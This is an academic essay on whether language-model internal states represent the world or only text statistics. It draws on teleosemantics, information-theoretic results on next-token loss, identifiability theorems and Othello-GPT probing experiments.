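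The causal reply also leaves the frog's case partly open. The dark shape caused the snap and the nourishment caused the survival, so both belong to the selection history. Another standard example is a population of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let them graze on higher ground, where richer pasture improved their health. Selection favoured this whole causal chain. Millikan and Neander can likewise agree on every causal fact about the frog and still disagree about which link in the chain its internal state represents.

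Some philosophers accept that nothing determines which of the rival contents a state has. Daniel Dennett considers this indeterminacy unproblematic. Bergman, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares it to vagueness and sees good reason to think that it doesn't extend to human beliefs. Accepting indeterminacy is reasonable for the frog, because it matters little whether the frog's state represents a fly or flying food. The choice matters more for a language model, because whether a state is about a city or about what people write determines whether it is wrong when people write something false.

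### Four kinds of failure in a model

People who say that a language model got something wrong may mean any of four things:

- The loss is high, because the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next.
- The output is false, because the sentence, as readers understand it, doesn't fit the facts.
- A mechanism malfunctions, because damage or a defect keeps some part of the system from performing its function.
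- A state misrepresents, because its content doesn't fit the facts.

Suppose a schoolchild's essay contains the sentence "The capital of Poland is Kraków", and the model gives "Kraków" a probability of 0.001. That token adds about 6.9 to the loss, but the continuation the model rated more likely, "Warsaw", is true, and the network need not contain any fault or error. Some loss is also unavoidable. For example, the best possible prediction for a fair coin toss is 0.5 for each side, which gives a loss of about 0.7 per toss.

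A model can produce a false output from an accurate internal state. Williams imagines a model continuing the words of someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from a state that matches the real relation between countries and their capitals, then move away from the truth because the speaker would probably be wrong. The false output would then have a low loss.

Malfunction also differs from misrepresentation. If a hardware fault corrupts some of its weights, a network may be broken and still print a true sentence. Conversely, the frog that snaps at a pellet has nothing wrong with its eyes or brain. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, a mechanism that is working properly can produce a false state in unlucky circumstances. On Neander's theory, misrepresentation is closer to malfunction, so the healthy frog isn't mistaken about the pellet.

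It is easy to confuse an image classifier's false output with an internal state that misrepresents. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum discussion of interpretability research, describes a classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. People can call this an error because they already have a standard for the correct label. That standard doesn't settle whether the state behind the label represents cats, or cats and certain raccoons. A commenter on the post suggests looking at what else the system predicts, since someone who really takes an animal for a horse will have expectations about how it will react to a carrot.

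### Warsaw and Kraków

In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear the news at first. Most still complete the sentence "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does a model that nobody has retrained. The model's answer is now false, but it is still the most likely next word, so the loss on newly written text stays about as low as before. The network has not changed, so nothing in it has broken. The theories disagree about whether any of the model's internal states has become false.

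On the simplest causal theory, no error has occurred. The words of the prompt caused the state before the move and still cause it, so the state has nothing to be wrong about. Neander's theory, if extended from perception to language models, gives a similar result. The network is sensitive to the words in the prompt but not to decisions of the Polish government, so the state is accurate as long as it responds to the words that training shaped it to respond to. An error would require something like a corrupted weight to disrupt that response.

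On Millikan's theory, whether the state is accurate depends on what explains the past success of the later layers that use it. If the explanation is that writers usually put "Warsaw" at that point, the state is accurate, because they still do. If the explanation must include the fact that Warsaw was the capital, which is why writers put it there, the state is now false, like a bee's dance about nectar that has since gone.

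On the version of Shea's theory that Williams uses, "Warsaw" is still a success for a model with only pre-training, because its task is to produce probable text. In preference tuning, judges can mark an answer down because it is false, so Williams holds that a tuned model can acquire the task of answering truly, in which case "Warsaw" is a failure. But the success of an output doesn't settle what the states behind it represent. The pre-trained model might reach "Warsaw" through a state that corresponds to the real relation between countries and capitals, or one that corresponds only to how their names occur together in text. After the move, the first state would be false even though the output succeeded.

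The reverse is possible too. Suppose someone asks this model, after the move, to write lines for a character who always names the wrong capital. The model might avoid "Warsaw" and write "Kraków", and the sentence would then be true even though the state behind it is false.

Egan's view seems to imply that there is no further fact to find. A researcher who studies how the model predicts text and a traveller who uses it as an atlas could describe the same state differently, and each description would serve its purpose.

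### Falsehoods that lower the loss

When people write the truth, a state that represents which cities are capitals and a state that represents what people write about capitals lower the loss equally well. Which state the model has matters only when people are more likely to write a falsehood. A false statement with a low loss is therefore the test case for any claim that training fixes content about the world.

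Warsaw is the easier test because the falsehood begins after training. Warsaw was the capital during training, so one can argue that the state was about the capital and is now out of date. The test is harder when the training text was wrong all along. Williams thinks "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the real capital. Suppose writers also often called Sydney the capital, and a state that led the model to do the same lowered the loss. Training would then have reinforced that state even though Sydney had never been the capital.

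A defender of world-involving content could appeal to the system the state belongs to, as Millikan does with bee dances, where a single rule links every dance to a place. If most of the model's states for countries helped in training because they matched the real capitals, the rule "this state stands for the capital" would also apply to Australia and would make the Australian state false. But the rule "this state stands for the city that writers name as the capital" explains those successes equally well, and it also explains why the Australian state helped in training.

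In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) raises a general form of this difficulty against Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. Mendelovici argues that theories like theirs have difficulty allowing for the possibility that objects have no colours and everyone's colour experiences have always been wrong in the same way. An error that never varies is easy to reinterpret as an accurate representation of something else, as DOG became accurate about the horse. A falsehood repeated throughout the training text is just as regular. If pre-training alone is to give a model states about the world, something in the training history must make a state that represents this falsehood as true count as false, even though the updates favoured it.

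## What next-token loss settles, stated exactly

To reach the lowest possible next-token loss, a network must distinguish any two situations that lead to different text in its training data, whether or not that text is true. It can ignore all other differences between situations.

### The cost of treating two situations alike

Suppose every text in a training set comes from a small island whose ferry runs on half of all days. The opening lines of each text make clear whether the ferry is running. The network could keep track of this as it processes the rest of the text, or it could treat both kinds of day alike. How much treating them alike would increase the loss depends on the rest of the text.

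The general version needs a few symbols:

- $W$ is the world state, one of a finite number of ways things might be, and $\pi(w)$ is the probability of state $w$.
- $C$ is the context, the further text after which the network has to predict a token. Its distribution is the same in every state.
- $Y$ is the next token, and $P_w(y \mid c)$ is its probability in context $c$ when the state is $w$.
- $p$ is an encoding, which gives each state a code $p(w)$. An encoding merges two states if it gives them the same code. A group of merged states is written $x$, and its total probability $\pi_x$.

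When the time comes to predict, the network has only the code and the context to go on. Let $L^*(p)$ be the lowest average loss that any predictor could achieve with those two things. Then

$$L^*(p) = H(Y \mid C, W) + \sum_x \pi_x \, \mathbb{E}_C\big[\mathrm{JS}_x(C)\big]$$

The first term is the average uncertainty about the next token that would remain for someone who knew both the context and the state. No encoding can reduce it. The second term is the cost of merging. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much a set of probability distributions differ from one another:

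$$\mathrm{JS}_x(c) = H\Big(\sum_{w \in x} \alpha_w P_w(\cdot \mid c)\Big) - \sum_{w \in x} \alpha_w H\big(P_w(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $\alpha_w = \pi(w)/\pi_x$ is state $w$'s share of the group's probability, and $H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$ is the entropy of a distribution $P$.

A predictor given only the group $x$, and not the exact state, minimizes its expected loss by averaging the predictions for the states in the group, weighted by $\alpha_w$. Its expected loss is the entropy of that average. A predictor given the exact state has an expected loss equal to the weighted average of the separate entropies, and the difference between the two losses is $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$. This difference is never negative, because the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies, and it is zero only if all the distributions in the group are the same. So merging states adds no loss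 exactly when they give the same next-token probabilities in every context that occurs in training.

Suppose that 90 per cent of contexts on the island are about other matters, such as school lunches, and the next token has the same probabilities whether or not the ferry is running. The other 10 per cent are questions about whether anyone got to the mainland, and the next token is always "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is 0.9 on days when the ferry is running and 0.1 on other days.

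A network that has merged the two states can do no better in those contexts than give each answer a probability of 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. With the states kept apart, the entropy would be 0.469 bits. Merging therefore costs 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits in the contexts about the mainland and nothing in the others, or about 0.053 bits on average. (A bit is about 0.69 on the natural-logarithm scale used for the earlier examples.)

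If every context about the mainland is deleted from the training set, the two states give the same predictions in all the remaining text, so a network that merges them can still reach the lowest possible training loss. If someone later asks it about the mainland, its expected loss will be at least 0.531 bits higher than the lowest a network that kept the states apart could reach, and it could be much higher. Training didn't determine what the network would do in such contexts, so two networks with the same training loss could assign high probability to opposite answers.

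If two states can be merged without raising the loss, adding text to the training set can change that. If merging them already raises the loss, it will still do so after text is added, as long as the old contexts still occur. The effect also depends on the probabilities of the states. If none of the training text describes a Poland whose capital has moved to Kraków, that state has probability zero. Merging it with the state in which Warsaw is the capital doesn't raise the loss, so the loss doesn't favor a network that is ready for the change.

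### What the lowest loss leaves open

The theorem sets a minimum on the distinctions a network needs to reach the lowest loss, but no maximum. An encoding that gave every state its own code would also reach that loss, since extra distinctions never make prediction worse. The simplest encoding that reaches it merges all the states that the training loss doesn't distinguish, and no others.

A preference for simplicity could go further and sacrifice distinctions that are useful but rarely so. Suppose one adds to the loss a penalty of $\beta$ times the entropy of the codes. Splitting a group in two is then worthwhile only if

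$$\mathbb{E}_C[\mathrm{JS}] > \beta \, h(\lambda)$$

where the divergence compares the average predictions for the two parts, $\lambda$ is the first part's share of the group's probability, and $h(\lambda)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. For the ferry, the gain is 0.053 bits and $h(0.5)$ is 1 bit, so the distinction survives only if $\beta$ is below 0.053. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, since weight decay acts on the weights and not on the codes. Whether gradient descent nevertheless behaves as if it had a penalty on the number of distinctions is an open question.

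Experiments with very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, illustrate how a distinction depends on the training text. One experiment used source code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and tested whether networks predicted real code better than code with its brackets shuffled. After training on code with all the brackets removed, the difference in loss was practically zero (−0.002). It was 0.46 when a tenth of the training code had its brackets and 0.78 when all of it did, although the training text never labelled code as balanced or unbalanced. In another experiment, networks trained on English, French and German had a higher loss on Italian and Finnish than on those three languages, and a higher one still on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script. Separately trained networks also disagreed with one another more on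 Italian and Finnish, and most on the manuscript. Almost any account of learning would predict these results, so they are better as illustrations than as tests.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes the best attainable loss, whereas gradient descent may stop above it. If a network's loss on the island texts is less than 0.053 bits above the minimum, it can't have merged the two states. But if only one context in a million were about the mainland, merging would add about 0.0000005 bits to the average loss, and no one would notice the increase. Nobody knows the unavoidable entropy of human text in general, so nobody knows how far a real language model's loss is above the minimum. The theorem also assumes the best possible use of each code, but a network could preserve a distinction internally and still fail to use it in its predictions.

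Even at the minimum, the result concerns only which states the network treats differently, and its outputs alone are enough to check this. It doesn't determine whether a single unit, a direction in one layer's activations, or a pattern spread over many layers carries the distinction. The activations for ferry days and other days can also lie close together or far apart without changing the loss, as long as the later layers can distinguish them.

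The loss also doesn't settle what the distinction represents. Suppose the island's ticket office opens on exactly the days when the ferry runs. Any code that separates ferry days from other days then separates days when the office is open from days when it is closed, at the same loss. Writers also tend to answer "yes" to questions about the mainland on those days. The problem of rival contents therefore remains even for a network with a perfect score, and choosing between the ferry and the writers' habits takes a philosophical argument about how text relates to the world.

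### How later tokens train earlier states

In the theorem, a distinction is useful if it helps in any training context. A transformer computes a separate state at every position in a text, and training shapes each state to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. For example, in the sentence "Oslo is the capital of Norway", information about the country in the state at "Oslo" does little to help predict "is", but it could help a great deal in predicting "Norway" five words later.

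In a transformer, attention lets the computation at one position use states from earlier positions. Since the loss covers all positions, an error in predicting "Norway" can lead training to change the state at "Oslo" earlier in the text. The exception is the final layer, where a state affects only the prediction of the next token.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, make this precise. For any chosen position and layer, they split the gradient of the loss into three parts that add up exactly to the whole:

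$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from the state's effect on the next-token prediction, and the pre-cached part comes from its effect on later predictions. The shared part, which doesn't pass through that state, arises because the network uses the same weights at every position, so an update that improves the state at one position also alters the states at others.

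A state can therefore exist at a position where it has no use, because the same computation is useful elsewhere. Male mammals have nipples for a similar reason, since selection favoured nipples in females and the two sexes share most of their development. Identifying a state's selected function requires looking at all the positions where the network computes it, because its effect at one position may be unrelated to why training produced it.

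Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers with some of the separate parts blocked to see how much each one matters. In one artificial task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated the tokens that had most often followed the token "A" in the first half. Detecting that the previous token was "A" does not help the network predict the next random token, but it needs this information to predict the second half. Networks trained without the pre-cached part (known as myopic training) could not learn the task.

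A more familiar test uses Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares. Researchers often train transformers to predict legal moves from earlier moves, and probes can then read the state of the board from the activations. At any point, the contents of some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. If only the loss on the next move mattered, training would not push the network to keep track of those squares.

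Rofin and colleagues repeated a training run with the same random seed and order of games, and calculated how far each part of the gradient pushed a square's representation towards its final form at each step. For squares that affected the next legal moves, the direct influence was positive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.85 to 12.38. For the other squares, it was indistinguishable from zero (−4.69 to 2.74), but the pre-cached influence (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared influence (2.93 to 9.91) were both positive. The network learned these squares less well than the first group, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

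This helps explain why earlier studies seem to conflict. Some found a model of the board inside such networks, while others found that the model broke down for boards with the same legal next moves. Under the theorem, two such boards are different states if some continuation of the game distinguishes them. A network with the lowest loss must keep them separate, but only because doing so improves its predictions of moves after the next one.

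The importance of later tokens varies with the task. On simple children's stories, myopic networks had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. But probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both. So the direct part produced most of the basic syntax but not something else that the stories required.

Repeating all of training takes too much compute for large models. Rofin and colleagues instead removed individual features from Gemma 2, a language model from Google, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features at both extremes of this comparison often had to do with code or other formal structure. The method shows what a feature does in the finished model and only approximates the influences at the end of training, so it can't show why the feature first appeared. A large effect on later predictions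 also doesn't amount to planning. The features that mattered most for later predictions were less useful than others for identifying upcoming tokens. This supports an earlier suggestion that a model's states often carry information about future tokens only because similar features help to predict both the next token and the ones after it.

### When the loss determines the representation

The theorem about merging leaves the vehicle open, but other results narrow it down. A representation is identifiable if every model that makes the same predictions must have the same representation, apart from some specified kind of transformation. The clearest results concern the last step of the computation. There the network has a vector $f(x)$ for the text so far and a vector $g(y)$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the probability of the next token is

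$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

The predictions don't determine these vectors uniquely. Multiplying every $f(x)$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and every $g(y)$ by the transpose of $M^{-1}$ leaves all the products $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) builds on a theorem showing that little other freedom remains. The theorem applies to two models whose vectors have the same dimension and which give the same probabilities for every text and token. If one model's vectors span the space (the diversity condition), a single matrix turns the text vectors of one model into those of the other.

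The reason is that probabilities fix the products. Choose any token $y_0$ for comparison. Then

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

The two models agree on the left side for every token, so they agree on the right. If there are at least as many suitable tokens as entries in the vectors, these equalities give enough linear equations to solve for one model's $f(x)$ in terms of the other's. Language models usually have far more tokens than vector entries. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with about a thousand entries.

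As a result, if a linear probe can read some property from the last layer of one of these models, a linear probe can also read it from the last layer of the other. Angles and distances can differ between the models, because an invertible matrix can turn a circle into an ellipse. If the diversity condition fails, Marconato and colleagues prove that the match holds only for the part of each vector that affects the output. The rest of the vector can differ in any way.

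A linear pattern in the vectors is also not evidence of any particular content. In many models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that the parts of these differences that affect the output are parallel exactly when the log-ratios of the two pairs' probabilities are proportional across all contexts. They point out that the same could be true of four meaningless strings of letters and numbers. The parallel differences reflect a regularity in token probabilities, which may or may not be related to the words' meanings.

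### Nearly the same predictions

The theorem applies only to models that make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained models never do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equal representations when the closeness of predictions is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that corresponds to the loss.

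The construction begins with a model in which each text vector points mostly towards the vector of one token. In a second model, the token vectors swap places, and each text vector moves with the token it points towards. Both models give the same token the highest probability for every text, but a token whose vector was next to that token's in one model may be far from it in the other. As all the token vectors get longer, both models give nearly all the probability to the top token, so their predictions for the other tokens hardly affect the divergence between the models. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 with token vectors of length 3 to 0.0001 at length 18. A measure of linear similarity, which would be 1 for equivalent representations, never rose above 0.001.

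Two models can both get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss even if no linear transformation relates their representations, at least when each input has a single right answer. Text usually allows several next tokens, but often only a few are plausible, and the loss barely depends on how a model ranks the thousands of others. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter measure that compares log-probabilities even for very unlikely outcomes, and prove that models that are close on this measure have similar representations. Ordinary training does not directly minimise this measure.

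They also found dissimilar representations among image classifiers whose representations had only two dimensions. In one network, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, while in another it lay between those for cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same loss on new images (1.19 and 1.18), but their predictions were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1. The example therefore shows that networks with similar losses can have different representations, but it doesn't show this for networks with similar predictions. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be smaller for large models.

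Most research on cities, truth and the like looks at middle layers, which these results don't cover. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend them to earlier layers under an extra condition. If the model's outputs are identifiable, then an earlier layer is too, up to a rotation, reflection or shift and an error of at most

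$$\epsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta$$

The constants $c_D$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. The number $1+L$ limits how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. If those layers preserve all distances, $L$ and the error are both zero. If they may double or halve distances, $L$ is 1 and the square root is about 1.7. The condition is difficult to check in a real network. It fails when later layers discard a distinction, because they then shrink the distance between two different activations to zero. So the theorem is little help with states that a probe can read but the network does not use.

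Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical from structural identifiability, which researchers often conflate. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining always produces the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches some hidden variable in the process that produced the data. The results so far concern only statistical identifiability, which, like the agreement between models that Landau and Keren discuss, doesn't settle what a representation represents. To prove structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues also assume, roughly, that the process by which hidden variables produce the data doesn't distort distances too much. Knowing the loss is not enough to establish that this assumption holds.

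The same is true of a result for next-token prediction in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025). It starts from the assumption that a hidden concept $z$ lies behind each text and that the next token depends on the text only through $z$. For a model that predicts perfectly, it follows that

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid x)\big] + b_y - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid y, x)\big]$$

where the averages are over the concepts that go with token $y$, and $b_y$ depends only on the token. If the token nearly always gives the concept away, the last term is close to zero. The model's log-probabilities are then weighted averages of the log-probabilities of the concepts, plus a constant, so with varied enough tokens a linear formula could recover the latter from the last layer. This would explain why linear probes work so often. But the concepts enter as an assumption, and the mathematics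 is the same whether $z$ stands for the weather or for a style of writing about it.

### Networks with different pasts

If many internal arrangements achieve nearly the same loss, something other than the loss must determine which one a network ends up with. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether training order has a lasting effect. Two small networks that classify images of handwritten digits started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the groups in the opposite order. Both then trained for a long final phase on the same images of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

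Within 10,000 updates, 16 of 20 such pairs matched in performance, with test accuracies of at least 97 per cent that differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Mutlu then compared their internal states using centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure. The score was 1 minus the average similarity in two layers, so zero would mean perfect agreement. The matched pairs averaged 0.139 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.127 to 0.153). In a longer run with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates, when the accuracies differed by 0.18 points on average. The difference in internal states showed no sign of disappearing, although Mutlu doesn't claim it was growing.

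The effect didn't require the networks to learn different digits first. In another version, both early phases included all ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs matched in performance, with an average score of 0.162. The score at 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115 with an activation function that let inactive units keep learning. It fell in all five pairs, but the sample was too small for the usual significance tests to confirm the drop.

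These results are compatible with the identifiability theorems. The matched networks were about equally accurate but gave different answers for around 3 per cent of the test images, so they had not learned the same function. The similarity measure also counts some differences that the theorems allow, because it ignores rotations but not every invertible linear transformation. The experiments had no comparison pairs that differed only in something trivial, such as the order of images within a phase, so it is hard to know how much of the score was due to task order.

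Probes showed that the two training orders had left much the same information in the networks. Mutlu froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations. With 50 labelled examples of each digit, the classifiers for the two orders differed in accuracy by 0.58 percentage points on average, and with 500 examples by 0.09. Someone who knew only the objective of the final phase could have predicted that both networks would distinguish the ten digits, but not how either would arrange them internally.

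## Whether next-token prediction selects states about text or about the world

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system with access only to the form of language can't learn what the language means. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how each islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus may send the signal for "coconut" at the right moments but has no way of connecting the signal to coconuts.

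Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. That still leaves the question of whether anything inside the octopus is about coconuts.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, have no strong intuition about whether the octopus represents the catapult. The octopus carries information about the catapult, since it can predict who will say what about it. But the story doesn't specify whether some internal state mirrors the catapult's structure, whether that state affects the replies, or what process produced it. They add that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists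 infer things too small to see. The story is a poor guide to language models because it leaves out the facts that theories of content depend on. Researchers can investigate some of those facts in a real network.

### The argument from pre-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pre-training alone can sometimes give a network states that are about the world. Their argument has roughly these steps:

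1. Text bears the imprint of the world, because the people who write it live in the world and describe it.
2. A network can predict text more cheaply by tracking the hidden causes of the text than by memorising the text itself.
3. So training on next-token prediction tends to select internal states that track those causes.
4. A state that training selected because it tracks something has the function of carrying information about that thing.
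5. So some states of a pre-trained network have functions, and therefore contents, that involve the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two kinds of function to answer the obvious objection that the network's only function is to predict tokens. On their account, the network's proximate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on language. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a state of affairs correctly, and success at these can depend on how the world is.

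This fits pre-training awkwardly, because the loss rewards a correct description only when it helps predict tokens. A correct description therefore looks more like a possible means of prediction than like the goal. Goldstein and Levinstein treat it as a means, suggesting that some internal grasp of physics would help a network predict the words of a physics textbook. That claim is easier to defend, and it is all a teleosemantic theory needs. A frog's visual state can represent prey even though natural selection favors catching prey only because it helps frogs survive and reproduce.

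### How the world gets into text

Coelho Mollo and Millière use examples from linguistics to support the claim that the world leaves an imprint on text. The verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events, and words for closely related things tend to appear near each other in sentences. They also point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because a chain of testimony connects them to it. A language model could be another link in such a chain. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts other parts of their case but agrees that such indirect links are no different in kind from many of our own.

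Williams sees a difficulty for a theory on which a state represents whatever tends to be present when the state occurs. People constantly write about absent, past, possible and fictional things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. The difficulty is smaller for lasting facts, such as which cities are capitals, because those facts affect what people write wherever they are.

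### Cheaper than what?

A network can use less storage by storing each fact once than by storing an answer to every question about it. If texts ask for the capitals of 200 countries in 50 different ways, a network that memorised every question separately would need to store 10,000 answers. A network that stored the 200 capitals and learned to recognise the 50 kinds of question would need about 250 items, and each new way of asking would add one item instead of 200. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about language in general, since there are far more ways to describe the states of the world than there are states to describe.

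They also appeal to the link between prediction and compression. If a network gives the actual next token a probability $p$, a suitable code can record that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a lower loss means a shorter file. But the file's length depends only on the probabilities, not on how the network computes them. Ignoring its own size, an enormous table with the same probabilities would compress the text just as well. Any pressure to represent hidden causes must therefore come from something besides the loss, such as the limited number of weights.

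There is evidence that training can move a network from memorising to a more economical method. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly does well. The network's internal complexity often drops at the same time. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. It first memorised sums, but later placed the numbers on a circle and added them there.

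The weak point is the comparison with memorising. The 200 stored items could be facts about which city is each country's capital, or facts about which name writers put after "the capital of". Either list has 200 entries and covers all 50 kinds of question. Williams similarly observes that the rival hypothesis doesn't require a network to record the frequency of every sequence. The network might instead capture the statistical relations among some important groups of tokens, such as the names of countries and cities. So even if tracking hidden causes takes far fewer resources than storing whole texts, it may take no fewer than storing a good summary of the texts.

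### What the updates reward

Williams holds that a pre-trained network's task is to produce probable text, but that it might do so either through a state that corresponds to the real relation between countries and capitals or from the statistics of their names alone. To test which it uses, Williams proposes altering the arrangement of the network's activations in two ways, once to match the real capitals more closely and once to match the patterns in which the names occur together. The test requires the real capitals and the name patterns to differ somewhere, as they probably do for Nigeria, whose largest city, Lagos, is not its capital. If the network relies on the real relation at some layer, the first alteration should improve its predictions more. For a pre-trained network, "improve" has to mean making the probable words more probable, even where they are false.

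The nearest experiment that Williams discusses is by Chen and colleagues, who in 2023 pushed the activations of two pre-trained models away from the values that fitted a city's true coordinates. The models became worse at naming the city's country. However, the researchers counted true answers, not probable ones, and didn't test a rival arrangement based on word statistics.

Titus (2024) thinks the statistical explanation is already the better one. *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* argues that a system understands language only if the meanings of its states help to explain its behaviour. In Word2Vec, an older program that assigns vectors to words, "policeman" and "man" get similar vectors because they occur in similar positions, such as "The policeman found the suspect" and "The man found the suspect". Position in text correlates strongly with meaning, so the vectors look as if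 they capture meaning. According to Titus, larger models succeed because of the same correlation, since training still optimises them for prediction. Titus is writing about understanding, which requires more than having states with content, but the contrast between the two explanations also applies to content.

Two other papers draw similar conclusions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that since training consists entirely of predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs a model has are about correlations between tokens. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) uses teleosemantics to argue that pre-trained models lack the kind of selection history needed to represent the world, and that their states represent co-occurrence statistics instead. It doesn't treat this as a serious defect, because it also argues that a system can understand something without states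 that are about the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that learning by predicting words doesn't show that a network represents only words, since representing the world could be an efficient way to predict them. They add that much of human cognition also consists of learning statistical patterns. Their objection succeeds against the argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, which commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It is less effective against Titus, who accepts that a network might become sensitive to meanings as a way of predicting text, but asks for evidence that one has. Titus thinks experiments on the causal structure of networks are a promising way to get that evidence, but finds the results for BERT, an earlier language model, unconvincing.

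The comparison with the frog also doesn't carry over completely. The frog's snap brings it food only if prey is there, so the prey is part of how the snap leads to the frog's survival. In pre-training, the program scores the network's output by comparing it with a token that someone has already written, so nothing in Poland plays a part between the output and its score. The city is involved only earlier, as a cause of both the preceding words and the next one.

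Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, uses this difference to object to the whole approach. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures that evolved to feed and flee, and Cojocariu argues that it loses its explanatory force when the selection is for adequate language. On this view, a model's connection to things in the world is inherited rather than direct. Grindrod likewise doubts that functions acquired in training could be directed at particular things in the world. These objections are strongest against theories like Millikan's, because a predicted token succeeds if it matches the text, whatever the facts are. They are weaker against a theory like Shea's, which allows relations between internal states and the world to explain success at a task about text, provided that the network exploits those relations.

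### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to find such relations uses Othello, the board game that Rofin and colleagues also studied. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in the input indicated that square C4 is next to B4. On new games, its most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation,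 Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent at every layer. Probes that were small neural networks had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

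A sceptic could say that the probe had merely recovered the list of moves from the activations and learned the rules of Othello itself. Li and colleagues therefore intervened on the network. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. Then they let the network finish its prediction and compared its most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

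Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report the average number of mistakes relative to the altered board, counting both illegal moves that the network included and legal moves that it left out. The network averaged 2.72 mistakes without any intervention and 0.12 with the method of Li and colleagues. The method also worked for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, which makes it hard to argue that the intervention just replaced one remembered sequence with another.

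Nanda and colleagues also found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to tell black from white, while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The rules are the same for both players, so predicting a legal move depends on who owns each disc rather than on its colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for black, white and empty. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was then enough to change a disc's owner, and left only 0.10 mistakes on average.

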